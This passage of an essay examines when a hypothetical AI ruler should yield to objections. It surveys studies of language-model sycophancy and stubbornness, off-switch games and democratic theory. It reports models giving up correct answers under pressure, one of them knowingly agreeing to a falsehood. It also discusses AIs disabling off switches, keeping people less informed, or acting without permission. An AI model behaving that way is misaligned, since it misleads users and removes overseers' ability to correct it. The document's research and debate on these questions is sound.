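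For decisions whose results are known, the ruler can also test whether residents notice things it doesn't. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) offers a statistical test of whether experts use information that an algorithm lacks, and applies it to emergency doctors and a risk score for patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. It makes a case for involving experts even where the algorithm is much more accurate. The ruler could run the same kind of test on, say, 100 pairs of past plans that looked alike in every respect its model records, where one plan in each pair failed and the other succeeded. If residents knew nothing that the model lacked, they would have objected more to the failed plan in about 50 pairs. If they did so in 65, three standard deviations above 50, they had almost certainly noticed something the model left out.

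### Would a good enough ruler have included everything?

A critic could reply that all these examples involve badly built machines, and that an AI able to govern would already have thought of graves and bakers. This is partly true. A better reasoner would have fewer gaps, and it could include any feature that might matter, since extra features did little harm in the simulations.

No ruler's model can include everything. As Carey notes, nobody can carry out Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and all possible values, so any real system needs shortcuts, and each shortcut leaves something out. Intelligence also can't always make up for missing information. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's temperature and the way it conducts heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, which was much too low. Ord and colleagues use this as an example of a failure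 nobody could easily have foreseen, because radioactive decay, which heats the Earth, was still unknown. Experts can also leave out things that are known. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model neglected the decay of lithium-7, even though they understood the theory involved and knew how much was at stake.

The ruler could add to its list the possibility that it has left something out. This possibility doesn't predict any particular objection, so the ruler can't calculate likelihoods from it as it would from a hypothesis about the wells. The ruler can still describe roughly what objections would look like if it had left something out, as with the bakers. In the calculation above, the 2% chance of a fault represents this possibility.

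The claim that the ruler has thought of everything might also be wrong. Suppose the ruler is 90% sure of the claim, and thinks there is a 20% chance of a fault that matters if the claim is false. The chance of a fault is then 0.1 × 20%, or 2%, and the bakers' complaints should still lower its confidence in the plan from 98% to 86%.

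## How current AI models respond when people keep disagreeing

Nobody has built an AI ruler, but people argue every day with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and researchers have measured how these models respond. A model may give up a right answer because someone objects without evidence, which researchers call sycophancy, or it may keep a wrong first answer despite good evidence against it.

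*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants tested. Developers had trained those assistants partly on people's judgements of which responses were better, and people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. A model could therefore learn to agree with users whatever the evidence. In the "FlipFlop" experiment, reported in *Are You Sure?* (2023), researchers let a model answer and then challenged it with a line such as "Are you sure?", sometimes adding that the user had a doctorate in linguistics. The challenges gave no reason to think the answer wrong, but accuracy fell.

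### How selective a change of mind has to be

Changing an answer can also correct a mistake. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, work out when it helps overall. If a model gets a share *a* of yes-or-no questions right, changing its answers raises its accuracy only when

share of its wrong answers that it changes ÷ share of its right answers that it changes > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*)

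By Bayes' rule, a model's change of mind means its first answer was probably wrong only if the likelihood ratio, the rate at which it changes wrong answers divided by the rate at which it changes right ones, exceeds the odds that the first answer was right. For a model that is right 90% of the time, that ratio must be above 9. For a ruler that is right 95% of the time, it must be above 19.

Tang and Lin gave five models 1,989 questions from medicine, science and law, each with a text meant to settle the answer. They then told the model that another assistant, a specialist in the field, had given the opposite answer, without offering any reasons. All five models lost accuracy, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points. They changed wrong answers more readily than right ones, but not by enough to prevent the loss. In a smaller test of four newer models, only Claude Opus 4.8 was selective enough to avoid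 a loss, and it hardly ever changed an answer.

When the specialist also gave a short argument, GPT-4o mini corrected 70% of its wrong answers but abandoned 28% of its right ones. Because 92% of its first answers were right, it corrected about 57 answers out of every 1,000 and abandoned about 254 right ones. In the cases where it gave way, its first answer had been right 82% of the time.

The models took some account of who was objecting. Adding that the specialist might be wrong reduced the share of answers Claude Sonnet 4 changed, from 7.8% to 1.4%.

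### Stubborn and oversensitive at once

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found both failures in the same model. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it the answer of a fictional second AI, along with that AI's supposed accuracy. Gemma could see its own first answer in only half the trials.

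When a second AI disagreed with Gemma, Gemma changed its answer 85% of the time if it couldn't see its first answer and 39% of the time if it could. Seeing its first answer raised its confidence by about 0.21 on average, although this gave it no new evidence about the question. When the answer was hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule justifies, while supporting advice changed it by about the right amount.

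On a two-way question, a Bayesian should switch only if their credence in their own answer is lower than the accuracy of the adviser who disagrees. Gemma usually switched at much higher credences:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Likelihood ratio of its disagreement | A Bayesian switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 0.70 | 0.96 |

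When Gemma could see its answer and the second AI disagreed, its attachment to that answer partly offset its overreaction to the disagreement, and its confidence ended up only about 0.09 too high on average. A ruler could likewise seem to respond sensibly to objections because its attachment to its published plan happened to offset its overreaction to criticism. The result also supports asking a copy of the ruler that hasn't been told the decision to review the case.

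GPT-4o showed the same two biases, but all the models in this study are now old.

### Scoring a model against its own probabilities

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) score how models change their answers on questions with no agreed answer, such as whether an action is moral. They ask a model how likely a claim is, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. From its answers, they calculate the probability the model should give the claim after seeing the evidence, and compare that with the probability it gives.

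Atwell and colleagues also repeat the question with an opinion added, either a third party's or the user's. Suppose Bayes' rule applied to a model's own figures gives a credence of 0.67. The model answers 0.67 when nobody gives an opinion, 0.75 when a third party endorses the claim and 0.85 when the user does. The third party's opinion might be evidence, so the researchers count only the further rise from 0.75 to 0.85 as sycophancy. They found such shifts in many models. Sycophancy made the errors larger in most of the models that already overreacted to evidence, but in a model that reacts too little, it can bring the answer closer to the Bayesian one for the wrong reason.

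The same method could test a ruler by checking whether the credence it states after an objection follows from its own likelihoods. But this checks only whether the ruler's figures are consistent with each other, so a ruler that had misjudged its past decisions could still pass.

### Objectors who do not give up

Most experiments challenge the model only once. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, while firmly asserting a false answer changed 15–34%.

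*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to persistent disagreement. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who was sure of a false belief, never conceded and made a new argument on every turn, for up to 25 turns. The table shows how many of 100 false beliefs each model ended up endorsing without qualification. The counts include 2 to 8 questions per model on which the model didn't state the correct position even at the start.

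| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 |

In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained that the sensors detect metal, but agreed with the user on turn 12. In its written reasoning, it described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a correcting note, but it left the note out. Among models with readable reasoning, the correct position still appeared in that reasoning in at least half of the cases where the model gave in, and usually in more than 80%. These models seem to have given in without being persuaded.

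The simulated user would have kept objecting whether the model was right or wrong, so its persistence, like that of a resident who opposes every plan, was no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1). This was not apparent at the start, but by the tenth bad argument there was some evidence of it. Emotional appeals were the most effective. The model's position weakened on 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 22% of the turns that used plain disagreement.

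*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) reports that, when challenged persistently, every model tested eventually accepted, or stopped rejecting, claims it had called absolutely wrong.

Sycophancy seems to come largely from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objected was largely absent before assistant training and present in every version after it. When the user named another answer, most of the trained versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones, whereas a Bayesian would usually keep the firmly held ones.

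### When a bare objection helps

An objection without reasons can still be useful if it makes the model check its work. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations with and without one objecting line, about 760,000 times across eleven models. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom wrote out a new calculation unless someone objected, but it did so in 70–91% of replies to most polite objections. Between 85% and 94% of those recalculations reached the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually gave way without showing a calculation, and when a user asserted the opposite answer, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

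The objection itself gave Sonnet 4.6 no information about the arithmetic, but recalculating did. Huang and Zhang gave the model an earlier answer that included a full calculation with one planted error. When a user questioned the answer, the model was less likely to correct it than when the same wrong answer came without any working. They tested only one model on 21 problems, and follow-up results were mixed, but an AI ruler's 400-page case for a reservoir could make an error harder to correct in the same way.

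Their study also shows that how often a model changes its verdict depends on how the user objects. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini's rate of changing its verdict rose by 38 percentage points when the user stated the opposite view and by 5 when the user only expressed doubt. For Sonnet 4.6, the increases were 3 and 15 points.

### Training models to resist and to accept

A model trained to stand firm might also ignore good corrections. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) found that training models only to resist persuasion left them unable to accept right answers. Training them both to resist and to accept persuasion worked better. It also helped when a strong model discussed questions with a weaker one. Without this combined training, the pair's accuracy depended on which model spoke first.

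Training a model both to keep right answers under pressure and to correct wrong ones does not always work. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models. On one set of questions, teaching Llama 3.1 8B only to keep right answers made it 33 percentage points less likely to give way under pressure, but also about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when shown real evidence. After training on both skills together, no model improved at both on all four sets of questions. Before any of this training, the models corrected themselves less often when the user presented the evidence as their own view than when the same text appeared as a reference note. An AI ruler that did the same would undervalue what its residents know.

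Newer models show a similar trade-off. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested how often models adopted an answer that contradicted their own. The contradicting answer was right in half the cases. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time when it came from the user and 98% when it came from a source described as trustworthy. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 21% and 27%. Opus 5 was much harder to mislead than Sonnet 5, but also much harder to correct.

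Shapira and colleagues argue that we should judge a model's change of mind by the support it could see, since it can't know in advance which claims are true. By that standard, Sonnet 5 was right to trust the good source but trusted the user too much, while Opus 5 had roughly the opposite fault.

In some trials, the models were told that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer. They still followed the user's false claims about as often as before. Sycophancy may therefore not depend on seeking immediate approval, and a ruler that didn't need its people's approval could still give their bare assertions too much weight.

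### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, the company asks Claude to be honest even when that is unwelcome, and to avoid flattery. It also says that if Claude's moral reasoning leads to a conclusion that seriously conflicts with values most people share, Claude should take this as a strong sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing it seems. OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in its Model Spec, and the 2025 versions said that a model should not change its position just to agree with a user.

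In Bayesian terms, mere insistence has a likelihood ratio of 1 under OpenAI's rule, while a clash with widely shared values has a ratio well above 1 under Anthropic's. Neither rule specifies how far confidence should fall. Anthropic's rule would be hard to apply to the reservoir, because the ruler and the resident might disagree about whether flooding a cemetery seriously conflicts with what most people value.

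### Why these results are not likelihood ratios

A model can treat an objection correctly whether or not it changes its answer. Suppose an objection is three times as likely to be raised when the model's answer is wrong as when it is right. A model that was 95% confident should fall to 86% and keep its answer, while one that was 70% confident should fall to 44% and switch. Someone who saw only the answers might call the first model stubborn and the second sycophantic, though both gave the objection the same weight. Consistent with this, Huang and Zhang found that objections changed far more answers on questions where the model was already uncertain.

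How often a model gives way therefore depends on its starting confidence and its training as well as on the objection, so a ruler cannot judge how strong an objection was by whether it changed its own mind. Most of these experiments also cannot be used to estimate a likelihood ratio, because the researchers scripted someone to contradict the model whatever it answered.

They also chose the challengers in ways that differ from a ruler's situation:

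| Study | Who objected | What the model knew about them | How often they objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | An invented AI | Its stated accuracy, from 50% to 100% | Once, without reasons |
| Tang and Lin | An unnamed or specialist assistant | Its specialism, and sometimes its reliability | Once, with or without reasons |
| Shapira and colleagues | The user or another source | Sometimes its past accuracy | Once |
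| Huang and Zhang | A scripted user | Nothing | Once, without reasons |
| Tang and colleagues | An AI playing a user | Nothing | Up to 24 times, with a new argument each time |

Only some of the challengers were weaker than the model. Kumaran and colleagues included advisers less accurate than Gemma and stated their accuracy, but those advisers were presented as AIs and objected only once. In one SPINE test, the researchers replaced Sonnet 5 as the simulated user with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 without telling DeepSeek V4 Pro, which then collapsed on 75 of the 100 questions instead of 92.

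None of these studies tests a stronger model against weaker people who keep objecting after it has explained itself, or measures what happens when someone repeats an objection many times without new reasons. The results show that more capable models do not automatically weigh objections well, but they are not enough to predict how a far more capable ruler would behave, because its developers might train it differently and its people would sometimes know things it did not.

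A closer test would give a strong model questions that it gets right about 95% of the time and pair it with people who are right less often but have local knowledge and are free to agree or object. Researchers would record who still objected after the model's explanation, have some of them repeat their objection without adding anything, and compare the model's confidence at each step with how often it was wrong in such cases.

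## When to re-examine, delay or give way

After hearing the objections, the ruler may be 86% confident in the reservoir, but it still has to decide what to do. It can respond to an objection by lowering its confidence, re-examining its case, delaying the decision or yielding to the objectors, and it can do any of these without the others. If a resident reports a wrong total on page 212, the ruler may check the page while remaining just as confident in the plan. If she raises a serious doubt about the pumps on the night that a flood reaches the wells, the ruler may become less confident but still switch the pumps on, because it has no time to check.

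### How thorough a second look should be

Priest treats lowering one's credence and re-examining one's evidence as separate responses. Someone may lower her credence without re-examining her evidence, perhaps because she has no practical way to do so, or re-examine it and remain as confident as before. The student who pointed out a comma error to her professor was less likely to be right than a colleague would have been, but checking a comma takes the same steps whoever noticed it. If the ruler decides to resample a well because a resident doubts the results, it should take as many samples as it would if another AI had doubted them.

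Whether to check depends partly on what else one could learn in the time it would take. Priest calls the knowledge one gives up by checking the epistemic opportunity cost. In one of her examples, a woman works out that the tip on a bill should be $47 and a less able companion says $48. She should become less sure of her figure, but if she has already started reading the Treaty of Versailles, settling a one-dollar difference is not worth interrupting her reading. In another, a man is confident that the sun is shining and has a low opinion of the person who denies it, but he may as well check, since he only has to glance out of the window.

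Rereading its own case takes an AI ruler nearly as little effort as that glance, so lack of time is seldom a good excuse for not doing it. But rereading is unlikely to expose a blind spot. Drilling a new test hole or asking an outside team to rebuild the rainfall model would be more likely to find one, but would take much more time and effort.

Pharr (2024) takes a firmer line in *The distinctly zetetic significance of disagreement* ("zetetic" means "to do with inquiry"), arguing that people who are inquiring into a question together should keep their views when someone worse placed to answer it disagrees. In one example, Jack and Jill disagree about how people built the Ring of Brodgar, a stone circle in Orkney. Jill works with a specialist dig team and has the latest data, while Jack, an amateur, has only the findings of earlier digs. After they share their evidence, both can see that hers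 is better. Pharr concludes that Jack should defer to Jill's answer until he can produce better evidence, although he may tentatively keep his own answer in order to investigate it further.

Priest would probably agree about this case, because Jill's extra data may well explain why they disagree. The two views differ when the better-placed party cannot explain the disagreement, and in those cases Pharr's rule suits archaeologists better than rulers. Pharr counts only the evidence that people can put forward in discussion, which would exclude much of what the Cumbrian farmers knew. He also assumes that the inquirers face no pressing practical constraints. A ruler that holds firm may flood a valley, which is harder to undo than a mistake Jill can correct in print. The ruler could still adopt part of Pharr's arrangement by keeping its answer for now and paying the resident to go on investigating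 hers.

### What a review is worth

Suppose a mistaken reservoir would cost the town 100 if nobody caught the mistake in time. A review costs 2 and finds half of all mistakes. Before subtracting its cost, the review's expected value is the chance of a mistake × ½ × 100.

Two rulers heard the same objection. The first ruler's confidence fell from 95% to 86%, and the second's fell from 99.9% to 99.7%. A review is worth 0.14 × ½ × 100 = 7 to the first ruler, well above its cost of 2. It is worth only 0.003 × ½ × 100 = 0.15 to the second, which should skip it.

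A general review is worthwhile when the ruler is less than 96% confident. An objection with a likelihood ratio of 3 therefore changes whether to hold one only if the ruler started between 96% and about 98.6% confident. A ruler at 95% already had a slight reason to hold a review before anybody objected, and a ruler at 99.9% has no reason to hold one even after the objection.

An objection can help more by showing the ruler where to look. Suppose the ruler is 99.7% sure it is right about a dam, and a resident says the rock underneath is cracked. The ruler thinks cracked rock accounts for half of its remaining chance of error. If an error would mean a loss of 100, a geologist who would certainly find any crack is worth 0.0015 × 100 = 0.15, so the ruler should send her if her visit costs 0.1.

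One review may not be enough. If the ruler that is 86% likely to be right reviews its plan and finds nothing, its chance of error falls from about 14% to about 7%. A second review that finds half of the remaining mistakes is still worth more than the 2 it costs. If that review also finds nothing, the chance of error falls below 4%, and a third would be worth slightly less than it costs.

That calculation assumes that each review can find mistakes the last one missed. If a rerun of the ruler's own analysis finds only a tenth of its mistakes, then at 86% the rerun is worth 1.4, which is less than 2. An outside team that charges 4 and finds half the mistakes is worth 7.

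### Delay, and decisions that nobody can undo

The cost of 100 assumes that the town would have to live with the mistake. If the ruler could notice it later and undo it for 10, a review would be worth a tenth as much:

| Ruler's credence | Value of a review if nobody can undo the mistake | Value if the ruler can undo it for 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15 | 1.5 |
| 86% | 7 | 0.7 |
| 95% | 2.5 | 0.25 |
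| 99.7% | 0.15 | 0.015 |

With a reversible plan, the ruler would do better to go ahead and watch the results, even at 70%. It could lay new pipes, for instance, and reconnect the old ones if they fail, but it can't restore the cemetery. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, mentions other changes an AI might be unable to reverse, such as using up a non-renewable resource or permanently altering what people want. Altering what people want would also destroy evidence of the mistake. Thirty years after the flooding, most residents may never have seen the cemetery, and their not missing it would hardly show that the ruler was right.

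Delay makes sense if the ruler expects to learn something that could change its decision. Suppose a sound reservoir would be 40 units better for the town than keeping the wells, and a mistaken one 100 units worse. The ruler should then build rather than abandon the plan if it is more than about 71% confident that the reservoir is sound. At 86% confidence, building now has an expected value of 0.86 × 40 − 0.14 × 100, or about 20.

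The ruler could also wait until August to see whether the stream that will feed the reservoir runs dry. Suppose the stream runs dry in 80% of the cases where the plan is mistaken and 5% of those where it is sound. Waiting loses 3, because the town keeps drinking from the wells. If the stream runs dry, the ruler's confidence in the plan falls to about 28% and it cancels the plan. Otherwise it builds. Waiting is therefore worth 0.86 × 0.95 × 40 − 0.14 × 0.2 × 100 − 3, or about 27, which is more than building now is worth.

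Before the resident objected, the ruler was 95% confident, and building now was worth 33 and waiting about 32. Her objection was therefore enough to justify waiting until August, but not abandoning the plan. If the ruler were 99.7% confident, even a dry stream would leave it about 95% confident. It would build anyway, so waiting would waste 3.

The ruler can sometimes lose less by waiting if it changes the order of the work. It could first build the treatment plant and lay the pipes, which the town could also use with the wells, and leave the valley until last.

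### The off-switch game

Giving way means giving up the decision itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model of when a machine should do this. In the model, a robot wants whatever is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

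They prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad for her, however confident it is that the plan is good, because she will allow a good plan and stop a bad one. The proof depends on her choice reflecting what is good for her. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would gain nothing by waiting.

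Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of costing 40. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. A resident who never erred would block only the bad plans, so giving her a veto would be worth 9. If she misjudges a share *e* of good plans and the same share of bad ones, the veto is worth

0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.1 × *e* × 40 = 9 − 13*e*

This is more than 5 as long as she errs less than about 31% of the time. So she can be wrong three times as often as the ruler and still be worth giving a veto, because a bad plan does much more harm than a good plan does good.

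The resident who objects to 60% of bad plans and 20% of good ones also qualifies for a veto. With her veto, the plan's expected value is 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.4 × 40 = 5.6. But the ruler would do just as well to hear her objection and then decide for itself. After she objects, the chance that the plan is bad rises from 10% to 25%, and the plan is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 40 = −2.5, so the ruler would drop it anyway. With these numbers, an objection has this effect only if the person is more than 2.25 times as likely to object to a bad plan as to a good one, which is the ratio for someone who errs about 31% of the time. In this example, the ruler has a reason to accept a veto only from someone whose objection would have persuaded it to stop.

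Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example of someone who should not have a veto. A self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool alone, and it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child an off switch. The car has little doubt about what to do, and the toddler could hardly tell if it was driving badly. In general, a robot has more reason to wait for a person's decision when it is less sure of its plan and when the person more reliably allows good plans and stops bad ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

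The ruler uses its own estimates in this calculation, so overconfidence can lead it to refuse a veto it should accept. Suppose it thinks the plan is 99% likely to be good when the evidence supports only 90%, and a resident is wrong 20% of the time. It will value acting at once at 9.5 and allowing her veto at about 7.8. The correct values are 5 for acting at once and 6.4 for allowing the veto. Designers can't solve this by making the ruler doubt everything, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

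### When the ruler has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the robot accepts the switch because it can learn from how the person uses it. Once it has learned everything it can from people, that reason disappears. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes how the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, raised this objection to the approach of Stuart Russell, who co-invented the game. The article gives the example of an AI that sets out to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, and is uncertain only about which colour people prefer.

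The ruler might be in a similar position after studying its residents for many years. Suppose it knows that one of them will object to a plan, has taken her objection into account, and is still 99% confident in it. Acting is then worth 9.5, and letting her veto the plan is worth nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their model, in which the robot can learn about the person's preferences only from the switch. They warn that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

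Defenders of the approach reply that an AI which has truly learned what people want does no harm by not deferring to them. Critics answer that the AI may wrongly believe it has learned this, because its starting assumptions are wrong or because the evidence fits several accounts of what people value. A ruler whose model leaves out the cemetery could watch residents for decades and become certain of the wrong answer. It would then lose its reason to accept a veto when people most needed one, so designers who want a veto to survive have to base it on something other than the ruler's uncertainty.

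### Private knowledge and less reliable people

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one example, a woman wants an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the AI knows whether its code suits the old one or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and they pay as follows if the code runs:

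| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer has the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Her computer has the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks permission, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. Her best choice is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which gives an average result of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new one, because she then knows that any code it asks about is for the new system. So even an AI that shares a perfectly rational person's goals should sometimes act without her permission.

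Garber and colleagues prove that if the person can tell the AI everything she has observed, there is at least one optimal arrangement in which the AI never asks her. If the AI can tell her everything it has observed, there is at least one in which it always asks. In the reservoir case, the second result implies that a ruler that had told a perfectly rational resident everything it had observed would lose nothing by letting her decide. Real residents may not be able to use a 400-page explanation well, so letting them decide could lead to a worse outcome, but the better they understood the explanation, the smaller the loss would be.

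It isn't safe to judge such an AI by how often it asks. Garber and colleagues construct a case in which a better-informed person should receive fewer questions, because her extra knowledge makes it worthwhile for the AI to handle some cases alone. In another case, the person infers nothing from being asked. Giving her more information can then make the joint result worse, so the AI could have an incentive to keep her less informed. A ruler that controlled what residents could read would have the same incentive.

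Neth argues that even small human errors can remove the reason to defer. Suppose an AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Its value to her could be anything from −10 to 90, with every figure equally likely, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 on average if Alice always answers correctly. The gain is only 0.5, so the assistant should book without asking if her answers mislead it more than about 1.2% of the time. The ruler in the earlier example could tolerate errors 31% of the time because a bad plan would lose 40, whereas a bad hotel loses Alice only 5 on average.

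Neth accepts that the assistant may be right to book, but its willingness to defer then depends on its starting beliefs about what Alice wants. Russell and his colleagues had hoped that an uncertain AI would defer even if its designers had not described human preferences correctly. But giving the AI the right starting beliefs may be just as hard as describing those preferences.

The assistant could still listen to Alice and then decide. The statistician I. J. Good proved that this never makes it worse off on average if listening has no downside of its own. But if her answers mislead it 2% of the time, it will make the booking no matter what she says. Neth adds that the theorem holds only for an agent that maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An AI that gives extra weight to the worst case, or doubts its own updating, may prefer not to hear her.

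People may also have no single ranking of the options. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) allows for a person who can't compare two outcomes, perhaps because she has several sets of values in mind. A resident torn between clean water and the cemetery might veto the plan one week and accept it the next without having learned anything new.

### Reasons to give way to someone who may be wrong

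In these models, the ruler yields only when the person's judgement is likely enough to improve the result. Estlund's case against rule by those who know better does not depend on whether it would. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he holds that power over people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people can disagree about who the experts are. A resident could agree that somebody should run the water supply well and still ask who decided that the ruler's past decisions were good. If the ruler did, she has a fair complaint, and the ruler cannot answer it by citing its 95% confidence in the reservoir.

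On this view, the ruler should advise the town and let a procedure that residents can accept, such as a vote, settle the matter. The reason is just as strong when the ruler is 99.9% confident as when it is 86% confident. But on the earlier figures, if the town votes against the reservoir, the ruler should expect the town to lose about 20 at 86% confidence and nearly 40 at 99.7%. Estlund thinks democratic decisions have authority partly because democracy tends to decide better than chance, so his case would be weaker in a town that regularly voted for disasters.

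John Stuart Mill gives different reasons in *On Liberty* (1859). He argues that anyone who silences an opinion assumes their own infallibility. The opinion may be true or partly true, and even if it is completely false, people who never have to defend their true beliefs against it will forget the reasons for them.

Mill agrees that governments have to act on their best judgement even though they can be wrong, but says that we are entitled to act on an opinion only because others remain free to disprove it. By his argument, the ruler may build the reservoir over residents' objections, but it may not close the hearings for good, withhold its measurements, or stop a resident from having her own water tested after building begins.

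### If anyone can stop a plan

The case against yielding is that a ruler that gave way to every persistent objector would leave the town with contaminated wells. In the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, a single deputy could end a session of parliament and cancel everything it had passed, and by the mid-eighteenth century few sessions passed any laws. Residents who would benefit from the plan also have a claim on the ruler, because their children will go on drinking the water if one family's refusal keeps the wells in use.

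A numerical example supports this. Suppose each resident judges independently, objecting to 60% of bad plans and 20% of good ones, and the stakes are the same as before, +10 for a good plan and −40 for a bad one. The table compares the results when any one of several residents can block a plan with the results when five out of ten must object.

| Who can stop a plan | Good plans that go ahead | Bad plans that go ahead | Average value |
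|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 100% | 5 |
| One resident | 80% | 40% | 5.6 |
| Either of two | 64% | 16% | 5.1 |
| Any of three | 51% | 6% | 4.4 |
| Any of ten | 11% | 0.01% | 1.0 |
| Any five of ten | 97% | 17% | 8.0 |

Once three or more people each hold a veto, the results are worse than if nobody had one. Requiring five objections out of ten works much better than individual vetoes or no vetoes, although the advantage shrinks if residents make the same mistakes or object for strategic reasons. The problems with individual vetoes therefore don't rule out letting residents stop the ruler together. Estlund's argument doesn't support individual vetoes either, because a resident who blocks a plan for the whole town is also exercising power over her neighbours.

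Priest considers a similar worry about belief, that people who take their inferiors seriously will become "epistemic pushovers" and believe nothing. She replies that taking an inferior seriously usually means giving her view less weight than a peer's. For a ruler, it can also mean responding in a less disruptive way than giving way, such as checking a claim about cracked rock without stopping the project.

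Sometimes the ruler can exempt objectors from a plan and go ahead with it for everyone else. Mill thought that society should not interfere with choices that affect only the person who makes them, so a resident who distrusts the reservoir could keep her own well as long as only she drank from it. The ruler can't make a similar exception for people who object to flooding the cemetery, because the valley will either be flooded or not.

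If a decision can wait, the ruler could announce, along with its plan, how long it will wait, what findings would make it cancel the plan, and how many objections from a random sample of residents would stop it. Repeating an old objection would then not extend the delay, but a new measurement could.
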